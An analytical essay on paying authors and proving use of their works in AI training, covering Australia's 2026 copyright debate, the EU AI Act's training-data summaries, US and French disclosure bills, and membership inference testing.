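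These results depend mostly on the levy's rate and on how many works the money is divided among. GEMA proposed in 2024 that AI companies pay 30% of their net income from generative music. At a 30% rate, the novelist in the example would receive $5,250 if the money were divided according to sales.

A collecting society also has to decide which authors to pay and how much. Developers don't know how much any one book contributed to an answer, so the society must use a proxy such as sales, library loans or registration. Paying the same amount per title would reward anyone who uploads a thousand AI-written books. Dividing the money by sales would mostly avoid this, but it would pay famous authors the most, even though they may need the money least.

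### What developers already pay

Voluntary deals are the best evidence of what training rights are worth, though most of their terms are secret. In 2024 News Corp licensed its journalism to OpenAI in a deal reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years. Later that year HarperCollins invited some of its non-fiction authors to license their books to an AI company for three years at $5,000 a title, with half going to the author.

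At that price, a three-year licence for all 500,000 books in the example would cost $2.5 billion, about sixty times what the levy raises for books in the same period. Rights holders can fairly cite that gap when they complain that a statutory scheme would underpay them. But the developer chose those titles, and a licence for the average book would probably cost much less. The $3,000 per work that Anthropic agreed to pay in the Bartz settlement isn't a good guide either, because the settlement resolved piracy claims.

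Australia had hardly any market for AI licences to measure. APRA AMCOS, the country's music collecting society, told a parliamentary committee that no major AI platform had asked it for a licence in four years. Developers could train their models in other countries and had reason to hope that Australia would change its law.

### Australia rejects a free exception

The Productivity Commission, which advises the Australian government on economic policy, suggested an exception for text and data mining in an interim report in August 2025. The government rejected the exception on 26 October. Attorney-General Michelle Rowland, in *Albanese Government to ensure Australia is prepared for future copyright challenges*, objected that developers could use Australian works "for free and without permission". She asked an advisory group of creators and technology companies to consider whether to introduce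 a paid collective licence or keep voluntary deals. She also raised the idea of a small claims forum for copyright.

The consultation paper offered three options: voluntary licensing, a statutory licence and an extended collective licence. Thomsons reports that the paper acknowledged that statutory fees could disadvantage local AI firms, since foreign competitors might train for free under an exception. The paper also suggested that a licence could give Australian firms an advantage by removing legal doubt. In April 2026 the government repeated that it was not considering a mining exception, according to the Copyright Agency's *Government response to Senate Adopting AI inquiry* (2026).

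*AI companies' pitch of creatives-focused fund faces pushback in copyright law impasse* (So, 2026) reports that AI companies kept asking for an exception, and by July had offered in exchange to pay into a fund for creatives every year and build data centres worth tens of billions of dollars. Anthropic wanted to make Australia the second training base for its Claude models, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had visited in March and April. AdNews' *Copyright move unlikely in Office of AI announcement* (2026) reports that Anthropic would provide a pool of money if there were a simple system for making overall deals with copyright owners. *Australia AI copyright fight* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the governing Labor party was divided over the proposal.

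Josephine Johnston, who runs the Copyright Agency, a collecting society for authors, publishers and visual artists, told the press that a fund would leave creators dependent on future governments and on the technology sector's generosity. Michael Miller of News Corp Australasia wanted AI companies to negotiate directly with copyright owners.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese seemed to take their side on 15 July. In a speech at the University of Sydney, he said that no company should use Australian works to train AI unless the artist controls the use, including its price. "Anything less, is theft," he added, according to AdNews' *Albanese pledges to strengthen copyright laws to protect Australian creatives* (2026). Annabelle Herd, head of the record industry association ARIA, took this to mean that neither the government nor a technology company would set prices. Bell (2026), a Melbourne lawyer,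 expected legislation that would expressly prohibit training on Australian works without authorisation.

Hamilton Locke's *No free pass for AI* reports that the government also wanted to "unlock AI training in Australia" and was still considering statutory and collective licences. Ministers could reconcile this with artists' control only if they counted a collective decision, or a chance to withdraw, as control by the artist. Two days after the speech, Gilbert + Tobin's *Australian Government announces mandatory AI standards for large-scale data centres* (2026) still described copyright reform as unresolved.

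### The two options tabled in the Senate

On 15 September David Pocock, an independent senator, tabled screenshots of a confidential consultation document called "AI on Australian Terms". It contained two options, according to Information Age's *Government's secret AI copyright proposals exposed* (2026):

1. Once a developer had made financial deals with enough rights companies, it could train on any Australian material that its owner had not protected.
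2. Developers would sign deals with collecting societies and other rights holder organisations, which would also license the works of non-members in the same industry.

Under both, a creator who wanted to keep a work out of training would have to "digitally protect" it.

The second option is an extended collective licence. Australasian Lawyer's *Former ACCC chair urges government to rethink proposed AI copyright reforms* (2026) describes the proposals as a choice between paying into a central fund and making a minimum number of deals.

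The first option is much worse for most authors. If a developer needs ten deals, it can sign the ten cheapest sellers that satisfy the rule and has no reason to pay an eleventh. A novelist whose publisher is not among the ten gets nothing unless the government adds a fund. She can still protect her book and try to sell a licence, but the developer already has the ten it needs. Under the second option, a society would at least have to pay her something.

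Much also depends on what counts as digital protection. If a line in robots.txt is enough, a publisher with its own website can refuse quite easily, but if the law requires a paywall or a lock, nobody could refuse training while keeping a page open to readers.

Michaelia Cash, the opposition's legal affairs spokesperson, called the plan a mining exception "with an opt-out bolted on". That fairly describes what the first option would mean for everyone outside the required deals, but it is less accurate for the second, since a developer would have to pay before using anything. Labor replied that it was still consulting and wanted creators to have control and compensation.

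In late October the University of New South Wales publicised another framework, Copyright Plus. *Copyright Plus proposes a fairer deal for creators* (2026) presents it as a way to improve creators' position "without turning back the clock on AI". The government's options had much the same aim, so Copyright Plus will be judged on who sets the price and who can refuse.

### Data centres as a bargaining chip

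OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, Ann O'Leary, met Australian officials in the week of the leak. She reportedly said the company was not ready to discuss training models in Australia while copyright remained a "gating problem". Dean Ormston, the chief executive of APRA AMCOS, accused AI companies of using their size to press governments into ending the duty to pay, one country at a time. He said his society wanted them to train models in Australia under licence: "Tell us what you need and we'll negotiate a price."

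Australasian Lawyer cites expectations of $150 billion in data centre investment over ten years, but much of that investment doesn't depend on copyright. Information Age reported in September that Anthropic had agreed to lease part of a proposed $32 billion data centre hub in Queensland, which still needed the local council's approval. Unless the law changes, Anthropic is expected to use the site to run Claude, not to train it. OpenAI had signed up for an Australian data centre the year before.

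Companies that serve Australian users have a reason to put some computers nearby, whatever the law says about training. A new exception might attract training centres as well. To judge whether that is worth the loss to authors, the government would need to know how much extra investment training would bring. The $150 billion figure doesn't separate investment in training from other investment.

### The former regulator's objection

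Rod Sims, a former chair of Australia's competition regulator, said in November that the government's plans could turn the country into a "tax haven" for AI companies. He had led the work on the bargaining code that made Google and Meta pay $1 billion to Australian media companies. He wanted AI companies to negotiate or let courts decide.

Developers had told the government that individual deals were impractical. Sims answered that developers would have to deal with far fewer suppliers than the supermarkets Coles and Woolworths do. This is a good answer for newspapers, record labels and large publishers, but not for the bloggers and photographers whom developers can't trace. A collective licence makes most sense for their works.

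Sims also argued that copyright law affects AI in much the same way in Australia as in the United States, and that the companies were therefore asking for something they could not get at home. Sims overlooked fair use, a defence that protected training in the cases against Anthropic and Meta and that Australian law does not offer.

### Whether a scheme would end voluntary deals

The Digital Creators Coalition predicts that voluntary licensing "will cease" if Australia adopts such a plan, and that creators would receive a tiny fraction of what their works are worth. The News/Media Alliance and its allies expect any pool of money to be overstretched and underfunded.

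They are right that a statutory price works as a ceiling. If the law lets a developer train on a novel for $27, the developer won't offer the publisher $5,000 for the same permission. A low rate would also be hard to raise, because developers would lobby to keep it and each author would have too little at stake to fight.

But the licence would cover only permission to copy, so if developers still needed lawful access, publishers could charge for access to archives and live news feeds. The loss would be greatest for works that are easy to obtain, such as ebooks and open websites.

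An extended licence is less of a threat because a publisher can withdraw and negotiate. Its main risk is that a collecting society sells too cheaply and developers then cite that price when negotiating with everyone else. The government could reduce this risk by making licences short-term and publishing their terms.

In November, Victoria Oakley, head of the global record industry body IFPI, warned Australia not to weaken copyright to suit AI companies, according to Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Global music industry body warns Australia against weakening AI copyright law*. ARIA released a poll of 1,524 adults in which 78% wanted to keep the rule that AI companies need permission and 9% wanted to change it. *Australians oppose copyright changes for AI training* (Laguilles, 2026) reports that support was at least 65% in every age, gender, income and education group. Even allowing for who released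 the poll, that is strong support for consent. But these figures concern whether to keep the permission rule, so they are weaker evidence of what the public thinks about a paid scheme from which authors can withdraw.

### Treaties and the Australian constitution

The News/Media Alliance told Albanese that the proposals would be "in clear violation" of several treaties. The claim was premature because the government had published no legislative text, but there are three serious problems.

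The first is the three-step test, which payment helps a scheme to pass. Countries added the test to the Berne Convention, the main copyright treaty, at a conference in 1967. According to the conference's report, paying authors could prevent unreasonable prejudice from some industrial photocopying. But payment doesn't settle whether a use conflicts with a work's normal exploitation. A statutory licence is therefore more likely to pass the test for old photographs that nobody sells for training than for journalism that publishers already license.

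The Berne Convention also prohibits making authors' rights depend on any formality. An author who must register a book or add a technical signal to refuse could argue that this requirement is a formality. Defenders of an extended licence reply that she has her rights from the start and merely uses the signal to leave a contract. This reply is more convincing if she can withdraw by sending a letter than if she has to put a digital lock on every copy.

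The other treaty problem is who gets the money. The Digital Creators Coalition argues that a fund for Australians alone would breach the country's free trade agreement with the United States, which requires equal treatment of American rights holders. But if the fund paid everyone whose work developers used, most of the money would probably go abroad, because Australian works are a small part of most training sets. The scheme would then be much harder to justify as support for Australian culture. Senftleben's cultural funds would face a similar treaty problem if they helped only local authors.

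Sims also raised a constitutional objection. Australia's federal government may acquire property only "on just terms", and he suggested that foreign rights holders could challenge the plan on that ground. They might lose. In 2012 the High Court upheld a law that forces record labels to license recordings to radio stations and caps the fee at 1% of a station's revenue. But that cap was part of the statute that created the labels' rights in 1968. A new AI licence would cut back rights that authors already hold, so the government would need a better argument that the fee was fair.

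### Where Australia stood in December 2026

On 24 November a parliamentary committee on AI recommended making it "easier and fairer" for creators to get paid by companies that train large language models in Australia, with strong penalties for companies that don't comply. It also called for transparency about training data. *AI is learning from creators' work* (Bansal, 2026) says the report doesn't explain how the payment would work. *Labor wins Coalition support for AI copyright change despite backlash* (Cedar News, 2026) reports that the main opposition parties supported finding a new way to compensate artists, while the music industry still opposed any change. Yet in *The certainty AI companies want is called a licence*, APRA AMCOS welcomed the committee's finding that creators must keep control of their work.

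Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI* points out that the recommendations do not bind the government. In early December the government was still consulting, and it expected to have draft legislation in early 2027.

Four days before the committee reported, the law firm Shine Lawyers began investigating a possible class action against OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Anthropic. Bansal sees a conflict between a payment scheme, under which training may go ahead, and a lawsuit claiming that training needed consent. A new law could avoid the conflict by applying only to future training and leaving past claims to the courts.

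The committee's wording leaves a larger gap because it refers to companies that train models in Australia, and the largest developers train theirs elsewhere. Unless some of them move their training to Australia, a scheme limited to local training would collect almost nothing from them, however high the rate. A levy on AI products sold to Australians would apply wherever the models were trained.

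## Proving use of a work, and training abroad

The lighthouse novelist can opt out of training, but this helps her little if she cannot find out which developers ignored her opt-out. Her country's copyright law also does not apply if a developer copied her book abroad. The EU's AI Act addresses both problems by requiring developers to publish a summary of their training data and calling on them to respect EU opt-outs even in models they train outside the EU.

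### The EU's summary of training content

Since August 2025, anyone who puts a new general-purpose model on the EU market has had to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of its training content. Developers have until August 2027 to do this for models that were already on the market. The duty also covers free, open models. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the form developers must fill in.

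| Part of the form | What the developer must state | What it may leave out |
|---|---|---|
| 1. General information | Its name, the model, the date of release in the EU, types of content, languages, and the amount of text, images, sound and video in broad ranges | Exact amounts and the mix of sources |
| 2.1 Public datasets | The name of each large dataset (over 3% of the public data of its kind) and a general description of the rest | The works inside each dataset |
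| 2.2 Private datasets | Whether it has commercial licences, and for what kinds of content; the names of other private datasets if publicly known | The names of licensors |
| 2.3 Crawled data | The crawlers' names and behaviour, the dates, the types of site, and the top 10% of domains by amount of content | Smaller domains and individual pages |
| 2.4 User data | Whether it trained on users' data, and from which products | The data itself |
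| 2.5 Synthetic data | Which AI models generated training data | Details of how it used them |
| 2.6 Other sources | A description of anything else, such as material it scanned itself | Titles |
| 3. Data processing | How it respects opt-outs and removes illegal content | Trade secrets about its methods |

Small companies need to list only the top 5% of domains or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. The form requires no information about documents that a chatbot retrieves to answer a question.

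The novelist could seldom learn from even a carefully completed form whether a developer used her book. Her website is probably too small to be among the top 10% of domains, and a developer that bought and scanned the printed book could describe its scanning in general terms. The form helps her most if the developer used a public dataset such as Books3, because she can look for her title there. A large newspaper is more likely to find its domain on the list.

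The Commission chose this level of detail because the Act requires only a summary and requires the Commission to protect trade secrets. It recommends, but does not require, that developers tell rights holders on request whether they scraped a particular site. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but it will not check whether a developer used a particular work. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* criticises the broad ranges, under which a developer with 11 trillion tokens of text ticks the same box as one with 100 trillion. Open Future had proposed precise figures instead.

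### What developers have disclosed

The largest developers were slow to publish summaries of their training content. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only five documents to assess in January 2026, none of them from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. The Swiss AI Initiative's summary for its Apertus models scored best, and a Microsoft document that resembled the form scored worst. Microsoft's answer to a question about public data was "Microsoft follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

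By early December 2026, the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker from the same project, listed 80 summaries, including some from all six of those developers and from the Chinese companies ByteDance and DeepSeek. It also listed 46 models that seemed to need a summary but for which the researchers found none.

The new summaries reveal little. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) names one public dataset, Common Crawl, without saying which of its many versions OpenAI used. In the field for a list of domains, OpenAI gives categories such as "region-specific portals". The question about whether the developer has bought licences has boxes for yes and no, but OpenAI added and ticked a third box marked "Other". The summary also says that OpenAI's crawling began in about March 2013, more than two years before the company existed. The pages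 from those years presumably came from someone else's crawler, but the summary names only OpenAI's own.

Google likewise lists sectors such as education and government when asked for the domains used for its Gemma 4 model. In August the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported that no developer had named the sites it crawled. The lab gives most large developers a C or D, but its grades are stricter than the law because it counts optional fields as compulsory. The domain list is compulsory, however, so its absence is the most serious of these gaps.

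Some small developers have done much better. Pleias, a French company that trains on openly licensed and public domain text, received top marks. It has fewer rights holders who might sue it than OpenAI does. Bria AI also scored well, although Blankvoort and colleagues note that it trains only on licensed data, and the form requires relatively little information about such data.

Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce the rules. If it insists on the domain lists, newspapers and picture agencies will learn much more than they can now, but most novelists will not.

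### American disclosure laws

California has required developers to describe their training data since 1 January 2026. Goodwin (2026) explains that they must post a high-level summary covering 12 categories of information for any generative system they have made available since January 2022. The categories include whether the data is under copyright and whether the developer bought or licensed it. An author learns almost nothing from a "yes" to the copyright question, since most of the web is under copyright. The first filings from OpenAI and Anthropic were broad and did not describe particular datasets, according to PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026).

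The TRAIN Act, a bill in the US Congress, would instead let an author ask about her own work if she declared a good-faith belief that a developer had used it. A federal court could then issue a subpoena. *Transparency and Responsibility for Artificial Intelligence Networks (TRAIN) Act of 2025* (2025), from Senator Welch's office, describes the subpoena as a demand for records sufficient to identify the works used. If the developer failed to comply, courts would presume that it had copied her work unless it proved otherwise.

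This would help authors most before they sue. Once a lawsuit is under way, American courts can already make a developer produce its training data, as one did with Midjourney. But few novelists can afford to start a lawsuit just to find out whether they have a case.

The TRAIN Act reached the House of Representatives in January 2026 after nearly two years in the Senate (Robertson, 2026, *AI transparency bill TRAIN Act introduced in US House*). Chen, writing for a Berkeley law journal, thinks President Trump might veto it. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

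### The French presumption of use

A French bill that Senator Laure Darcos introduced in December 2025 would shift the burden of proof without requiring a subpoena first. In any civil dispute, a court would presume that an AI provider had used a protected work if some indication about the system's development or its outputs "makes such use plausible", as quoted by Music Business Worldwide. The provider could rebut the presumption by proving that it had not used the work.

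Suppose a chatbot describes a minor scene in the lighthouse novel that no review mentions. This makes it plausible that the developer used the book, so the developer has to search its datasets and show that the book isn't there. If it finds the book, or kept no records to search, it loses on this point. It may still win the case, because using a work isn't necessarily infringement and the EU's mining exception may apply.

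The rule would encourage developers to keep good records, which American law discourages by awarding damages for each work. The rule's weakness is that the evidence need only make use of a work "plausible". A chatbot can learn the plot of a famous novel from reviews, so a developer might have to disprove the use of thousands of books because its chatbot can describe their plots. The presumption also applies to providers of AI systems, so it could fall on a small firm that built a product on someone else's model and has never seen the training data.

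France's Conseil d'État, which advises on draft laws, gave a generally favourable opinion on the Darcos bill, which concerns a presumption of AI use of protected works, on 19 March 2026 (Szczepanski, 2026, *Presumption of AI Use of Protected Works*). The Senate adopted the bill unanimously on 8 April. On 12 May, however, the leaders of the National Assembly's political groups left it off the June agenda (ActuIA, *Darcos Bill Dismissed in the Assembly*). Szczepanski's *After the Senate, the Darcos AI Bill Faces Its True Test* (2026) had warned of industry pressure and a hesitant government. In late July, Dreyfus' *How could the presumption of use of cultural content by AI providers* (2026) reported no progress beyond the bill's transfer to the Assembly. According to CEPIC's *Presumption of use, or how to deal with 'unfair use'* (2026), a similar approach is emerging at EU level.

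### Testing a model from outside

An author who gets no information from the developer can try to test the model. A model tends to give text slightly higher probabilities if it was trained on that text, and a membership inference test checks for this difference. The tester gives the model a page of the novel, records the probability it assigns to each word, and compares the result with what would be normal for a page it was not trained on. It is hard to know what is normal, because some pages are more predictable than others. The strongest tests therefore involve training many additional models, some with the page and some without it.

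In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), Hayes and colleagues ran one of these tests on models with up to a billion weights. In realistic conditions, its score (AUC) stayed below 0.7. This means that, given one text the model had trained on and one it had not, the test would pick the training text less than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Many results for individual texts also depended so much on chance variation in training that they were no better than a coin toss.

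Zhang, Das and colleagues make a more basic objection in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2025). Outsiders can't measure how often a test wrongly indicates that a model was trained on a book, because they would need the same model trained without the book and can't make one. Testers often use newer books for comparison, but then the test may only be detecting the difference in age.

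Zhang and colleagues do accept evidence from random markers. Suppose the novelist picks one nonsense sentence at random from a list of 1,000 and hides it on her website. If a model later assigns that sentence a higher probability than each of the other 999, the chance of coincidence is only one in 1,000. But this test works only if the model has memorized the sentence. In *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* (2024), Meeus and colleagues could not detect medium-length sentences that appeared 100 times in a fairly small model's training data. They could detect longer sentences repeated 1,000 times, but a novel has no room for that much repetition, and removing duplicates from the data would eliminate most of the copies.

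Zhang and colleagues also accept long word-for-word passages as proof. Researchers obtained this kind of evidence when they recovered *Harry Potter* from Llama and from commercial chatbots, but models retain too little of most books for anyone to recover such passages.

Another test asks a model to pick out the original passage from a book when it is shown beside three paraphrases. Rosenblat, Tim O'Reilly and Strauss, in *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data* (2025), gave this test to OpenAI's models using 34 books from O'Reilly Media, which O'Reilly founded. On passages behind the publisher's paywall, GPT-4o scored 82% on the same AUC scale, while the smaller GPT-4o mini scored about 50%. Both models' training data ended at the same date, so the age of the books is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The result is decent evidence that OpenAI trained on some of the books, but it can't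 show where the company got them.

Publishers and collecting societies can prove use more reliably than single authors because they can combine weak evidence from many works. Maini and colleagues tested whole collections in *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) and reported no false alarms. Their method needs comparable texts that cannot have been in the model's training data, such as an author's unpublished drafts.

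A test may make it plausible that a model was trained on one ordinary novel, which is all the French bill would require the novelist to show. Without such a law, the test will rarely be enough to prove use.

### Trade secrets, cost and scale

Developers mainly object that disclosure gives away trade secrets. xAI sued to overturn California's law and told the court that the law would "eviscerate" trade secret protection, according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026). It argued that finding good training data takes a lot of time and money. In early March 2026 the judge refused to suspend the law during the lawsuit, and xAI appealed. The judge criticized xAI for relying on "generalizations and hypotheticals", according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026).

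CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, which supports the law, objects that xAI is claiming material it took from other people as its own secret. The objection is a little unfair, since a customer list can be a trade secret even though nobody owns the customers. But the secrecy argument is much stronger for how a developer filters and mixes its data than for where the data came from. The EU form already leaves out the exact mix, and xAI has published summaries for two of its Grok models in the EU. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes the institute's appeals court brief, which argues that the public needs to know more about systems that large companies control.

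The objection about cost and scale is sound if the law requires a list of every work and its owner. Most web pages don't list their owners, and no developer could identify them for billions of pages. But searching a dataset for a particular book is much easier. The search engine in *Infini-gram* (Liu and colleagues, 2024) needs about seven bytes per token, so an index of 10 trillion tokens would take about 70 terabytes, a modest amount for a company that trains such models. *OLMoTrace* (2025) uses the same technique to match a chatbot's answers against several trillion tokens of training data within seconds.

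A right to ask whether a work is in the training data would suit novelists better than a longer public summary of that data. A novelist would submit a few passages, and the developer, or an independent body with access to the developer's index, would tell her whether they were in the data. Competitors would learn very little from the answer. Photographs would be harder to search for because they may have been cropped or resized.

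### A model trained in Singapore and sold in Germany

Even if the novelist finds her book in the data, that does not give her a claim in her own country unless the developer copied it there. Getty dropped the training claim in its London lawsuit because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. Developers do not have to state on the EU's form where they trained their models.

Suppose the novelist lives in Germany and has opted out in machine-readable form. A developer buys her ebook in Singapore, copies it onto servers there and trains a model. Singapore's exception permits this and has no opt-out, and German copyright law does not apply to copies made in Singapore.

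The developer then sells the chatbot to people in Germany. If it prints a chapter of the novel for them, the novelist can sue under German law, because the developer is making her text available to the German public. Under the Munich court's reasoning, she would also have a claim if the developer installed the model on a server in Frankfurt and the model had memorised her book, but it probably hasn't. If the developer does further training in Frankfurt on her novel, German law applies to the new copies and her opt-out counts.

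Otherwise she has no copyright claim in Germany. A German rival that copied her ebook in Frankfurt to train an identical model would infringe, but the developer in Singapore can sell the same product to the same customers.

### The AI Act and models trained abroad

The AI Act is meant to remove this advantage. Article 53(1)(c) requires developers to have a copyright policy that respects opt-outs. Under the Act's preamble, they should comply "regardless of the jurisdiction in which the copyright-relevant acts" take place, so that nobody gains an advantage by training under lower standards.

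Whether the Act can regulate training abroad is disputed. A developer in Singapore could argue that only the preamble mentions foreign training, and a preamble can't create a duty. Article 53 itself refers to EU copyright law, which does not apply to copying in Singapore. On this reading, the developer can ignore the novelist's opt-out and still have a policy that complies with EU copyright law.

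The best reply is that the Act regulates what developers sell in the EU, not what they copy in Singapore. Countries often set conditions on how imported goods are made. Article 53 also specifically mentions opt-outs, and it would achieve little if it applied only to models trained in Europe, since the leading developers mostly train elsewhere. This seems the better reading of the Act's purpose, but the text is unclear enough that a developer facing a large fine would probably contest it.

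Even if the Commission's side wins, the novelist gains less than she would from a copyright claim. The AI Office can fine the developer, but the Act gives her no damages, and the Office does not examine individual works.

The published summaries suggest that some developers apply opt-outs to models for the European market. OpenAI says in its GPT-6 Astra summary that it respects robots.txt rules addressed to GPTBot and takes steps to apply them to public web datasets too. This could help a site like the *Herald*, which blocked GPTBot but forgot to block Common Crawl's crawler. But the Act is not the only reason for these opt-outs, since OpenAI was already telling sites how to block GPTBot in 2023.

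### Whether strict rules only move training abroad

Developers often warn that strict copyright rules would drive training out of a country without helping its authors. The law allows this, as the Singapore example shows, but it is much less clear that copyright law is the main factor in where developers choose to train.

Japan's permissive exception took effect in 2019 and Singapore's in 2021, yet neither country has become a leading place to train large models. Stanford University's AI Index counted 40 notable models from American institutions in 2024, 15 from Chinese ones and 3 from European ones. American developers mostly kept training in the United States even though fair use was unsettled and Anthropic had to pay $1.5 billion over pirated books. Chips, electricity, investors and engineers probably matter more than copyright law, and the British government's assessment also pointed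 to energy and computing power.

This comparison doesn't prove that copyright is irrelevant, because American developers have generally expected to win on fair use. If they started to lose, Singapore would look more attractive. A company can rent computers abroad for a few months without moving its staff, so training could move abroad faster than most industries.

The industry's own warnings are weaker evidence. Pinsent Masons' *Let data be used to train AI, EU urged* reports an open letter in which 49 executives, academics and technologists, including Mark Zuckerberg, warned that companies would not develop generative AI in Europe unless they could use European data more easily. Several signatories stood to gain from looser rules, and the letter was about data regulation in general.

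The evidence is better for people who cannot easily move, such as academics. Handke, Guibault and Vallbé, in *Copyright's Impact on Data Mining in Academic Research* (2021), found that data mining makes up a smaller share of research in countries where academics need rights holders' consent for it. This suggests that strict rules prevent some work instead of sending it abroad. Start-ups with little money may be in a similar position.

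A country can also attach its rules to sales, as the AI Act does and as a levy on AI products would, so that developers can't avoid them by training abroad. A developer that objects would then have to withdraw its product from that country. The EU's disclosure rule has not made the large American developers withdraw, since all of them have published summaries for some of their models. But a vague summary takes very little effort to write. No large market has yet required a developer to license the works it trained on abroad before selling a model, so nobody knows how many would leave.
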